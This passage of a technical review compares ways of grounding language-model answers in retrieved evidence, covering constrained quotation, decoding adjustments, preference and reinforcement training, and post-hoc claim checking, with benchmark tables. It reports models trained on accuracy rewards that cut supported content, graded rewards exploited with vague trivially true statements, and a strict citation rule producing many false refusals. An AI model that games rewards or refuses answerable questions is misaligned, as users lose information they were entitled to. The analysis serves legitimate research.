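Signé and colleagues compared CHyD with three other ways of copying. The most informative comparison is with *SEMQA* (Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023), which is essentially CHyD without the mask. *SEMQA* introduced the format that CHyD uses, in which exact quotations supply the facts and free text joins them. Its models were given examples of such answers but wrote the quotations themselves, so the words in brackets are not guaranteed to come from the source.

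NEST, from Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution*, copies text partly to save time. At each step, it mixes the model's probabilities with probabilities based on similar places in the retrieved text:

p(w) = λ · p_model(w) + (1 − λ) · p_retrieved(w),

where λ is smaller when the match looks more reliable. If λ is small enough, NEST proposes a whole run of words from the source, and accepts each with probability

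min( 1, p(w) / (γ · p_max) ),

where p_max is the probability of the most likely token at that point. With γ = 0.05, the value in the main experiments, NEST always accepts a word that is at least a twentieth as likely as the model's favorite. The first rejected word ends the copied run. Li and colleagues found that this made a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 1.8 times as fast. Between 33% and 96% of the tokens in its answers came from the source, depending on the task and the size of the model, in runs that averaged 3 to 28 tokens.

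The third alternative, DistilBERT, is a small, older model that marks the start and end of a span in the passage and returns only that span.

Signé and colleagues ran the three generative methods with Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo and Qwen3-4B on four sets of questions. MedMCQA contains multiple-choice medical questions, and MESAQA contains medical questions with free-form answers. QuoteSum comes from Schuster and colleagues, and SEMAeroSQuAD covers aeronautics and space. All the prompts included the reference passage, so failed retrieval can't explain the differences. The table gives the range of the three models' averages over the four sets, except for DistilBERT, which has only one average.

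| Method | Exact quotations | ROUGE-L | MAUVE | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHyD | 0.985–1.000 | 0.444–0.461 | 0.589–0.766 | 2.8–3.1 |
| SEMQA | 0.639–0.871 | 0.435–0.472 | 0.610–0.681 | 1.3–1.6 |
| NEST | 0.913–0.990 | 0.409–0.466 | 0.529–0.649 | 2.9–4.6 |
| DistilBERT | 0.994 | 0.238 | 0.097 | 0.005 |

### How exact the quotations were

The second column shows extraction faithfulness accuracy, the share of quotations that appear word for word in a supplied passage. CHyD scored between 0.981 and 1.000 for every combination of model and question set. Its few failures seem to have come from models writing the opening bracket and the next letter as a single token, such as "[S", which did not trigger extraction mode. SEMQA's scores ranged from 0.371, for Mistral-Nemo on MESAQA, to 0.964. In one case, SEMQA put "anyone in the general public" in brackets when the passage said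 only "anyone".

Some of SEMQA's failures may be trivial, because the measure also counts a changed space or comma as an error. DistilBERT can only select text from the passage, yet it scored slightly below 1 because converting its tokens back into text sometimes changed the spacing. Signé and colleagues don't report how many of SEMQA's inexact quotations changed the meaning.

A system can also quote exactly but choose the wrong words. In one source passage, regulatory lapses had let 117 aircraft fly commercially without meeting safety rules. When asked for the number, NEST output "11" because it combined a digit it had generated with one it had copied. CHyD sometimes chose worse quotations than SEMQA did. When the prompt included four irrelevant passages as well as the right one, the overlap (F1) between Mistral-Nemo's quotations and the reference quotations was 0.390 with CHyD, compared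 with 0.516 with SEMQA. Averaged over the four main sets, though, the difference was at most 0.024 for any model.

DistilBERT quoted the exact reference answer for 66% of the aeronautics questions, compared with 19–40% for CHyD. It may have had an unfair advantage, since its training questions come from an earlier version of the dataset behind SEMAeroSQuAD. On MedMCQA, the figure was only 2%, compared with 38–51% for CHyD. A small extractive model like DistilBERT, which answers in under a hundredth of a second, may be enough when the answer is a phrase plainly in the text.

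### The effect on fluency

Signé and colleagues call the overall loss of fluency "practically non-existent". CHyD's average ROUGE-L was only 0.002 lower than SEMQA's with Llama, and it was higher with Mistral-Nemo. Elsewhere they report "modest reductions", which better describes the results for individual question sets. The table shows CHyD's score minus SEMQA's.

| Questions | ROUGE-L: Llama | ROUGE-L: Mistral | ROUGE-L: Qwen | MAUVE: Llama | MAUVE: Mistral | MAUVE: Qwen |
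|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | +0.012 | +0.101 | −0.007 | +0.009 | +0.410 | +0.001 |
| MESAQA | −0.006 | −0.034 | −0.012 | −0.013 | −0.058 | −0.022 |
| QuoteSum | −0.015 | −0.010 | −0.019 | +0.009 | +0.035 | −0.056 |
| Aeronautics, one passage | +0.001 | −0.025 | −0.005 | −0.014 | −0.038 | −0.006 |
| Aeronautics, five passages | −0.002 | −0.035 | −0.009 | +0.005 | −0.019 | −0.055 |

Mistral-Nemo's apparent gain with CHyD comes entirely from MedMCQA. That set's reference answers average about five tokens, but the prompt asked for complete sentences, so the scores probably depend mainly on how short the answers are. Signé and colleagues say they use MedMCQA only to assess extraction, yet they include it in the overall fluency averages. Without it, Mistral-Nemo scores lower with CHyD than with SEMQA on both average ROUGE-L (0.440 versus 0.463) and average MAUVE (0.726 versus 0.746).

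On the other sets, ROUGE-L was lower for CHyD in 11 of 12 comparisons, but never by more than 0.035. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the scores average only two runs with random sampling. The paper marks statistically significant improvements but not significant losses.

These scores measure how closely the answers resemble reference texts, so they can't establish how fluent the answers are. Schuster and colleagues used ROUGE-L as their automatic measure of fluency. On the part of QuoteSum based on real search queries, Google's PaLM 2 model scored 64.5 with SEMQA prompts and 54.7 with ordinary citation prompts. But when people rated 100 answers of each type, they found the SEMQA answers slightly less fluent.

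The same raters gave nearly perfect fluency scores to human-written SEMQA answers, so answers containing quotations can be fluent if the writer chooses short spans and connects them well. These writers had degrees in journalism or related fields, and the researchers had sent back one writer's early answers for quoting too much. Nobody has collected such ratings for CHyD, and Signé and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would be valuable.

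The small differences are also unsurprising because the mask affects only the words in brackets. Signé and colleagues don't report what share of the text was in brackets, but they note that on MESAQA the systems tended to quote keywords rather than sentences. CHyD's answer about the aircraft quoted only "117". An answer that quotes so little should read almost like ordinary prose, so the result doesn't contradict the lower fluency ratings in the previous section, which were for answers made almost entirely of quotations.

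But because the model writes freely outside the brackets, CHyD guarantees only the wording of each quotation, not the claim the sentence makes with it. If the model had written that "[117] planes crashed", "117" would still have counted as an exact quotation.

The clearest drawback of forcing exact quotation is slower generation. On MESAQA, whose passages average 831 tokens, CHyD took 6.0–6.6 seconds per answer, compared with 1.6–2.5 for SEMQA. Signé and colleagues say that the delay grows with the number of quotations, but the amount of source text seems to matter more. Adding four passages to the aeronautics questions raised CHyD's time from 0.8–0.9 seconds to 4.2–4.4, and SEMQA's from about 0.6 to 0.8. A likely cause is that CHyD builds a suffix tree for each question. If so, a system that always uses the same manuals could build the tree once and avoid most of the delay.

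### Exact quotations that don't support the claim

Quotations seem to make answers quicker to check. Schuster and colleagues' raters took less than half as long per word to check SEMQA answers as ordinary cited ones, although the SEMQA answers were also longer and used color highlighting to link each quotation to its source. But a reader who finds a quotation in the source must still decide whether it establishes the claim.

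*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models quote exactly when a prompt asks them to but no mask forces them to. It tested 14 models on 222 questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and gave every model the same guideline sections for each question. The prompt asked for two or three short sentences, with a short exact quotation after every claim.

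The researchers then followed each claim through three checks:

1. The claim has a citation.
2. At least one of its quotations appears in the cited section. They ignored differences in formatting, such as capital letters, and allowed an ellipsis in the middle.
3. The exact quotations together establish every point in the claim.

Text-matching software did the second check, and a model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, did the third. On 70 examples, DeepSeek agreed with one human annotator 91% of the time and with another 89% of the time. The table shows six of the 14 models. Its last column also includes claims whose missing evidence turned up in a search of the same guideline sections.

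| Model | Claims | Average characters per claim | With an exact quotation | Fully supported | Fully supported after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 165 | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 197 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 181 | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 240 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 230 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
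| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 166 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Eleven of the 14 models attached an exact quotation to more than 90% of their claims without any constraint on their tokens. Every quotation from Claude Opus 5 passed the text-matching check, so a mask could not have improved its result. A mask could help weaker models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, whose quotations passed only 69% of the time. CHyD's large advantage over SEMQA may therefore come partly from testing on small models. A mask might still be worthwhile for strong models where a single misquotation is unacceptable. An alternative that takes less compute is to check each finished quotation against the source, as some of the systems in the previous section do.

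Of Claude Opus 5's 401 quoted claims that lacked full support, 347 contained a detail missing from the quotation. In one, the model wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation supported the dose and the purpose but not the 12 weeks. Another 40 claims made a recommendation sound stronger than the source did.

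### Fuller answers and missing evidence

The gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 is partly due to how much each model wrote. Claude Opus 5 made 23% more claims, and its claims were 22% longer on average. Longer claims usually make more points, and a claim fails if any of its points lacks evidence. If each point independently has an 80% chance of being supported, a two-point claim is fully supported 64% of the time, but a four-point claim only 41%.

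However, claim length doesn't explain the whole gap between the two models. Among claims of fewer than 25 words that had an exact quotation, the quotation fully supported the claim in 81% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 59% for Claude Opus 5. For claims of 35 words or more, the figures were 72% and 28%. Overall, GPT-5.4 fully supported 405 claims and Claude Opus 5 fully supported 244, even though GPT-5.4 made fewer claims.

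This changes when the count includes claims whose missing evidence was in the sections the original model had read. Zhang and colleagues gave the judge model all those sections and each claim with an unsupported addition, and asked it to copy out the evidence for the unsupported part. With the recovered claims included, Claude Opus 5 had 560 supported claims and GPT-5.4 had 497. By this measure, Claude Opus 5 gave readers more supported information but left them to find much more of the evidence themselves. The study had no list of essential facts, so neither count measures how well the models covered what a clinician needed.

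The result after the search is probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers checked that the recovered passages were exact, but didn't submit them to the judge that had assessed the original quotations. For every model tested, the searching model returned an exact passage in 87–98% of cases, but some of those passages may not have fully established the missing point.

A small change to the prompt recovered some of the missing support. The original prompt asked for a "SHORT verbatim passage", which may have encouraged models to leave out evidence. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked for a passage that supported "EVERY point the claim makes", full support rose to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4. Part of the increase may be chance, since Claude Opus 5 averaged 41.2% over three runs with the original prompt and GPT-5.4 averaged 78.4%. Quotations became 27% longer across all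 the models, but neither of these two made fewer claims, so the change seems to have given readers more quoted text without reducing coverage.

### When a failed quotation becomes a refusal

A strict quotation rule can reduce coverage if the software discards the whole answer when a quotation fails. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested such a rule in a system called FullCite. After every claim, the model must name a document and quote it exactly. If the output breaks the rules, the system restarts the answer up to three times. If it still fails, the system replies that it cannot answer from the documents.

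They compared this constrained version with two others. One only told the model to follow the format. The other let the model write first, then replaced near-matching quotations with the most similar text from the cited document. The table shows results for the open models Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Scores are macro-F1 for yes/no questions and ROUGE-L for the rest, multiplied by 100.

| Questions | Prompt only | Constrained | Repaired afterwards |
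|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, factual | 26.7 | 12.5 | 15.3 |
| BioASQ (biomedical), yes/no | 81.8 | 63.9 | 69.5 |
| BioASQ, factual | 42.2 | 52.3 | 52.6 |
| BioASQ, list | 41.8 | 46.2 | 48.1 |
| BioASQ, summary | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 |
| ExpertQA (32 fields), yes/no | 60.7 | 38.5 | 48.4 |
| ExpertQA, list | 17.7 | 19.7 | 20.2 |
| ExpertQA, summary | 17.6 | 16.6 | 17.3 |

On ASQA, refusals rose from 0.2% with the prompt alone to 56.6% under the constraint, which seems to explain nearly all of the drop in score from 26.7 to 12.5. If refusals score close to zero and the other answers are as good as before, the score would fall to about 11.6. The same calculation gives 15.5 for the repaired version, which refused 41.7% of the time and scored 15.3. The remaining answers therefore seem to have been about as good as before. Many of the refusals were probably false refusals, since Yeginbergen and colleagues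 had tried to keep only questions with explicit evidence in the documents.

CHyD had no comparable effect on abstention. With one passage per question, its accuracy in recognizing unanswerable aeronautics questions was within 0.025 of SEMQA's for all three models. One likely reason is that CHyD always allows the closing bracket, so a model that can't continue a quotation can return to free text. CHyD also lets the model quote one word or nothing, whereas FullCite requires a quotation of at least 20 characters after every claim.

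Yes/no scores also fell sharply under FullCite's constraint. Yeginbergen and colleagues attribute the prompt-only version's advantage to missing citations, because it cited evidence for only 36% of BioASQ's yes/no questions, compared with 90% under the constraint. But omitting a citation doesn't correct a wrong answer, so this doesn't explain why the constrained version scored lower. Refusals don't explain it either, since they made up only 5% of BioASQ answers. The format may have affected the scoring, since answers with no citations at all scored just 38.6 on the same questions.

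Repairing quotations afterwards scored better than the constraint on all eight types of question in the table. In one example, a model wrote "culturally responsive learning environments" where the source had "responsible". The constrained version would have restarted the whole answer over that word, whereas the repair restored the original wording. For errors this small, repair gives the reader an exact quotation without losing the answer, but the system still has to check that the corrected passage supports the claim.

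## Adjusting the weight of the evidence in decoding and training

The soft grounding methods in this section adjust how strongly the evidence influences the answer, whereas a mask like CHyD's either allows a token or forbids it. A developer can set a high strength for a medical reference tool and a low one for a writing assistant. Some of these methods change the model's probabilities as it writes, and others train the model to stay closer to its sources.

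### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which computes two sets of probabilities for the next token. One comes from the full prompt and the other from the same prompt without the evidence. The method then favors tokens that the evidence made more likely:

p_new(w) ∝ p_with(w) · ( p_with(w) / p_without(w) )^α

The strength α is a number that the developer chooses. At α = 0, the model writes as usual. Suppose that only two words are possible and α = 1:

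| | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the evidence | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability without the evidence | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ratio of the two | 3 | 0.5 |
| Probability with the evidence × ratio | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Scaled to add up to 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The first word's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.9. It would rise to 0.79 at α = 0.5 and to 0.98 at α = 2. If the evidence doesn't change the probabilities, the method has no effect at any value of α.

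Using a ratio could harm fluency, because it can favor a word that the evidence makes more likely but that is still a poor choice. Suppose the natural next word has a probability of 90% both with and without the evidence, while an odd word has 1% with it and 0.01% without it. The odd word's ratio is 100, so at α = 1 its probability rises from 1% to about 50%.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on eight models of up to 30 billion parameters. One test, NQ-Swap, replaces the answer in each passage with a random false one and counts how often the model gives the passage's answer. LLaMA-30B gave that answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% of the time with α = 1. With the original passages, the same change raised its accuracy from 23.8% to 34.0%.

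The gains were much smaller for FLAN-T5, the only model family in the test that had been trained to follow instructions. Its 11-billion-parameter version rose from 73.0% to 77.1% on NQ-Swap but fell from 85.5% to 82.5% with the original passages. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to FLAN-T5's earlier training on those questions. Almost all models in use today have had instruction training, so FLAN-T5's results are probably the better guide to what the method would add now.

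Shi and colleagues measured the quality of news summaries with ROUGE-L. The score rose for all eight models, from 25.8 to 31.8 for LLaMA-30B on one dataset, but this shows only that the summaries shared more wording with the reference summaries. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) points out that the method also doubles the computation, because it needs two passes through the model for each token.

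### Self-RAG's adjustable weight

*Self-RAG* (2023) applied an adjustable weight to whole segments of an answer, typically a sentence, instead of single tokens. Its developers trained Llama 2 models to grade their own work with special tokens. These indicate whether a passage is relevant, whether it supports the segment and how useful the answer is. The system writes a candidate segment from each retrieved passage and ranks the candidates by

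score = p(segment) + w_rel · s_rel + w_sup · s_sup + w_use · s_use,

where each s is the probability that the model assigns to the best grade of that type. The default weights are 1 for relevance, 1 for support and 0.5 for usefulness. A developer can change them without retraining the model.

On ASQA, raising the support weight increased citation precision and lowered MAUVE. The paper's explanation is that longer, more fluent answers tend to contain more claims that aren't fully supported. But length also affects MAUVE, so the score may have dropped only because the answers got shorter.

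A second comparison in the paper suggests that training a model to ground its answers need not reduce coverage. The researchers trained another 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the same questions and answers, but without the passages and grades. When both models received retrieved passages, this model had a citation precision of 5.0% and its answers contained 31.0% of the listed facts, compared with 66.9% and 30.0% for Self-RAG. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since even in 2023 ChatGPT reached a citation precision of 65.1% on the same passages with no special training.

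### Grounded Decoding

Context-aware decoding compares the model's predictions with and without the documents. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Decoding*, instead removed the question. Their method, published in June 2026, combines a prediction from the question and documents (p_full) with one from the documents alone (p_docs), both following the answer written so far:

q(w) ∝ p_full(w)^(1−η) · p_docs(w)^η

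At η = 0, this is standard RAG. As η approaches 1, the model increasingly writes whatever would naturally follow from the documents, regardless of the question. A token that is unlikely in both predictions usually stays unlikely, so the method should be less prone to jumps like the one from 1% to 50% above.

In the adaptive version, η changes with every token:

η = ρ / (1 + ρ), where ρ = ρ_max · r · c.

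Here ρ_max is a fixed maximum. The trust score r depends on how relevant the search engine rated the passages. The disagreement score c measures how much the two predictions differ, using their Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of the KL divergence in MAUVE). Both scores run from 0 to 1. In a sample sentence about a novelist born in Trieste in 1947, η was 0.06 for "The", 0.66 for "1947" and 0.64 for "Trieste", so the documents had the most influence on the date and birthplace, where an invented fact would do the most damage.

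Shihab and colleagues describe a high disagreement score as a sign that the model's memory conflicts with the evidence. The score can't measure this conflict directly, because both predictions come from the same model reading the same documents. A high score may instead mean that the prediction at that point depends on the question, for example because the documents mention several people and only the question identifies the right one. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that the method may struggle with such documents.

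The researchers tested every method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same passages and prompt. The prompt already included a strict instruction to use only the documents, so the results show what each method adds to that instruction. FActScore is the share of individual facts in generated biographies that a reference text supports.

| Method | Citation precision | Citation recall | Correctness on ALCE | FActScore | MAUVE |
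|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 45.1 | 50.2 | 42.5 | 71.2 | 0.88 |
| Context-aware decoding | 48.3 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 74.5 | 0.85 |
| Grounded Decoding, fixed weight | 55.2 | 56.5 | 48.5 | 81.2 | 0.89 |
| Grounded Decoding, adaptive weight | 58.4 | 58.9 | 50.2 | 84.5 | 0.89 |

Most of the gain came from the fixed weight. The adaptive version's biographies had 23.4 facts on average, compared with 24.5 for standard RAG, so it didn't get its higher FActScore by saying much less. Multiplying these averages by the FActScores gives about 19.8 supported facts per biography for the adaptive version and 17.4 for standard RAG. However, the adaptive version took 25.0 milliseconds per token, twice as long as standard RAG.

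Shihab and colleagues conclude that Grounded Decoding maintains fluency, but their only evidence is MAUVE. Nobody rated the answers for fluency or usefulness. The difference of 0.01 from standard RAG is within the margin of error, and the drop of 0.03 for context-aware decoding is at the edge of it. The researchers also warn that a very high weight may make answers less specific, especially on ELI5, where a good explanation needs more than the retrieved facts.

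### Training for faithfulness or for instructions

A developer can also train a model to rely on its evidence, which avoids running the model twice for every token but may weaken its other abilities. *Dancing in Chains* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect and for the reverse, in which training other abilities weakens reliance on evidence. It used LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B, two small models from early 2023.

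In one experiment, researchers trained LLaMA-7B first on tasks that require a source document, such as answering questions from passages and summarizing news, and then on general instructions. After the second stage, its instruction-following score, as graded by GPT-4, rose from 0.30 to 0.74. Faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers, measured by an automatic check of whether the source entails each sentence, fell from 0.82 to 0.55. The model's answers also became longer, which leaves more room for error, but faithfulness fell substantially even among answers no longer than the reference.

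For the opposite direction, they trained Vicuna-7B, which already followed instructions, on the document tasks. The first two rows of the table show the effect, and the last two show attempts to keep both abilities.

| Training added to Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness: summaries and full-sentence answers | Faithfulness: short extracted answers | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
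| Document tasks only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Document tasks mixed with general instructions | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| The same mixture, then 2,000 selected answers | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Mixing the two kinds of data recovered most of the lost ability to follow instructions. The method in the last row adds rejection sampling, in which the model writes many answers to each prompt, automatic judges score them, and training continues on only the best one. This raised faithfulness above the level reached by training on document tasks alone and brought instruction following to within 0.02 of the original model.

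The loss from 0.79 to 0.49 was probably due more to the training data than to grounding. Reference answers in the document tasks averaged between 6 and 76 tokens, compared with 305 in the instruction data, so the model also learned to answer briefly. When Wu and colleagues looked only at answers whose length had hardly changed, the instruction score fell by 22.0% instead of 36.8%. Brevity therefore seems to explain a good part of the loss, but not all of it.

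The gains in faithfulness are also less certain than they look. Vicuna initially scored only 0.10 on extracted answers, partly because the test required an exact span from the passage and Vicuna didn't follow the prompt's format. For rejection sampling, the researchers used the same kind of faithfulness score to select answers and later to test the model. The tests included datasets that the model had not trained on, but no human ratings.

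### Context-DPO

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained models on pairs of answers, one that follows the passage and one that contradicts it. In one example, the passages describe the footballer Bobby Moore as American and Željko Komšić as the leader of the United States. The question asks for the head of state of Moore's country. The preferred answer is Komšić, and the rejected one is Charles III, the answer a model would give from memory.

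The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( p(y_w) / p_0(y_w) ) − log( p(y_l) / p_0(y_l) ) ] ),

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, p is the model in training, p_0 is the original model and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the original model. The constant β controls how far the model may move from where it started.

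On questions with one altered fact, Qwen2-7B followed the passage 24.0% of the time before training and 74.3% afterwards. Llama-2-7B went from 61.5% to 92.3%. Training Qwen2-7B on the preferred answers alone, without the rejected ones, raised its score only to 24.8%, so the model seems to have learned to put the passage first from the comparison with wrong answers.

Bi and colleagues report that this did not harm the models' general abilities. Their evidence is TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where no score changed by more than about two points. They used its multiple-choice version, which doesn't measure how well a model writes or how much it leaves out. They note that they haven't tested the method widely on ordinary retrieval tasks. The training rewards models for repeating false statements, so it would probably increase the errors that RAG-Stress measured when a passage is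 wrong. It suits systems whose documents, such as a company's current price list, should always take priority over the model's memory.

### How rewards for accuracy shorten answers

More recent work uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. If the score depends only on accuracy, the easiest way to improve it is to say less, because every extra claim could be wrong.

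In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, on a mixture of short-form questions, long-form questions with a document and long-form questions without one. A long answer earned 1 point if every claim in it had support and 0 otherwise, minus small penalties for bad formatting and lack of detail. On requests from FACTS Grounding, the share of answers with no unsupported claim rose from 35.0% to 79.4% for MiMo and from 47.1% to 79.4% for Qwen.

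The answers also lost much of their content. The table shows the average number of claims and supported claims (claims multiplied by claim-level accuracy) per answer, before and after training. LongFact contains prompts for detailed accounts of a topic, and FActScore contains prompts for biographies.

| Test | Model | All claims | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding (document supplied) | MiMo-7B | 14.2 → 5.4 | 12.1 → 5.1 |
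| FACTS Grounding (document supplied) | Qwen3-4B | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| LongFact (from memory) | MiMo-7B | 23.3 → 15.9 | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| LongFact (from memory) | Qwen3-4B | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| FActScore (from memory) | MiMo-7B | 19.7 → 11.3 | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| FActScore (from memory) | Qwen3-4B | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |

When MiMo was given a document, training removed about seven supported claims per answer and fewer than two unsupported ones. This is the clearest sign in these studies that training for grounding can reduce content that the evidence supports. Some of the lost supported claims may have been padding, since the study didn't check which facts each answer needed. The improvement in accuracy may also be inflated, because the model that judged this test also provided the training rewards, and an answer with no claims counted as correct.

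The biographies show that shorter answers don't always contain less correct information. Most of the original claims in them were wrong, so the models could cut many claims and lose few correct ones. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, found the same with Qwen3-8B. Their training reduced the number of claims in its biographies from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only from 8.8 to 8.6.

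Binary retrieval-augmented reward, a training method, gives an answer 1 point if it contradicts none of the web pages retrieved to check it, and 0 otherwise. The model never sees those pages during training, so it learns to be careful with its own knowledge rather than to follow a source. It also learned to decline to answer short questions when unsure. On PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while correct ones fell only from about 20% to 18%.

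### Keeping the detail

An all-or-nothing reward gives a model no reason to include a correct claim, since leaving it out scores just as well. Something else has to keep the answers informative. Chen, Asai and colleagues relied on a penalty for moving away from the original model, and trained the new model to maximize the average of

reward − β · KL(new model | original model).

When they set β to 0.001 in one experiment, the model produced very short, uninformative answers. Raising it to 0.003 prevented this. Their main 8-billion-parameter model used 0.001 without this problem, so the right value seems to depend on the model. Wang, Yang and colleagues had removed this penalty, which may be one reason their answers lost so much supported content.

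They instead penalized answers for lack of detail, but the penalty was too weak to keep answers from getting shorter. It deducted at most 0.2 points, whereas a single unsupported claim lost the answer a full point. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, a two-claim answer that takes the full penalty is entirely right 90% of the time and scores 0.70 points on average (0.90 − 0.20). A detailed ten-claim answer is entirely right only 60% of the time and scores 0.60 on average, even with no penalty.

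Wang, Yang and colleagues also tried two alternative rewards. One rewarded an answer if a model judge rated it more informative than the original model's answer. This barely increased the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge rated the shorter ones higher. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the original answer. It made answers longer late in training but gave the lowest accuracy of the three rewards on all the long-answer tests.

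Counting claims has another weakness, which is that the extra claims may be irrelevant. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, saw this in an early experiment. Asked who Leon Wildes was, their model said that he was an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Their solution was a reward with three parts:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0),

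where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that web pages support. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance. The table shows how different combinations affected Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over six sets of questions that it answered from memory. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the new model's answer to the original's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
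|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail gave the highest precision and many more supported claims than the original model, a large improvement by the usual measures of support and content. But these answers had the lowest win rate with the judge because much of their content was off the point. Adding the relevance reward fixed this but lowered precision by a few points.

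Even when the reward was for precision alone, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 per answer, although total claims fell from about 46 to 40. The "+1" in the formula may have helped preserve correct claims, since an answer consisting of one correct claim scores 0.5 and one consisting of nine scores 0.9. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had no human ratings to confirm the judge's preferences.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines its factuality training with a readability reward, based on a model of human preferences, and a penalty for excessive length. A length penalty makes sense if the model pads its answers, but it would add to the pressure to omit facts if the main reward already favors brevity.

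### Effects on other abilities

Factuality training doesn't seem to make models much worse at unrelated tasks. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on ten benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and programming. Its average score was 61.6 before training with the binary reward and 62.2 afterwards. When they made the model guess instead of declining to answer, it got as many PopQA questions right as before training, so it had not forgotten the facts. However, they planned to stop training whenever a score fell by more than 10%, which makes a good result more likely.

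Open-ended writing was the most sensitive to the choice of reward. On AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares answers to everyday requests, the score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the binary reward, but to 42.2 with a graded reward based on the share of supported claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues conclude that graded rewards are easier for a model to exploit, for example with vague statements that are trivially true. However, their graded reward seems to have had no relevance term, which is what restored the win rate in the Llama experiment. Wang, Yang and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between graded and all-or-nothing rewards.

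Results in mathematics depended on the model. Wang, Yang and colleagues included mathematics problems in their training and tested the models on the 2024 AIME, a difficult competition for American high-school students. MiMo-7B's score rose from 49.2% to 65.0%. Qwen3-4B's score stayed at 62.5% in one version of the training and fell to 55.0% in another. The researchers suspect that their mathematics problems were of lower quality than those in Qwen's original training. If so, the data caused the drop, not the reward for accuracy.

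## Removing unsupported claims and declining to answer

A system can also let the model write freely and apply the grounding constraint to the finished draft. It usually does so in four steps:

1. Software or a model splits the draft into sentences or single claims.
2. A checker, usually an entailment model or another language model, compares each claim with the evidence.
3. The system keeps the claims that pass, and rewrites or deletes the others.
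4. If too little is left, the system refuses to answer.

Suppose someone asks for the adult and child doses of a medicine. The draft answer gives both, but the retrieved leaflet covers only adults. Deleting the unsupported child dose leaves a correct but partial answer. A system that gives only complete answers would refuse, and the reader would lose the adult dose too. The child dose may be unsupported only because the search missed a leaflet that gives it. The system that checks claims against the leaflet can also wrongly delete the adult dose, even though the leaflet supports it.

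### What VeriCite gained from a draft

Qian, Fan and colleagues tested the value of a draft in *VeriCite* (2025). Their system first drafts a cited answer from all five retrieved passages, and an entailment model deletes every sentence that its citations don't support. The language model then writes a separate answer from each passage it rates as useful, and the entailment model checks these sentences too. Finally, the language model merges the remaining sentences into one answer.

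The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on ASQA's 948 questions, with parts of the system removed. Coverage is the share of the listed short answers that appear in the response, and citation F1 combines citation recall and precision.

| Version | Coverage | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cited answer | 38.4% | 69.5 |
| Full system | 41.6% | 77.7 |
| Selected evidence only, no draft | 39.2% | 73.6 |
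| Checked draft only, no selected evidence | 38.6% | 75.4 |
| Draft and selected evidence, no checking | 41.6% | 68.9 |

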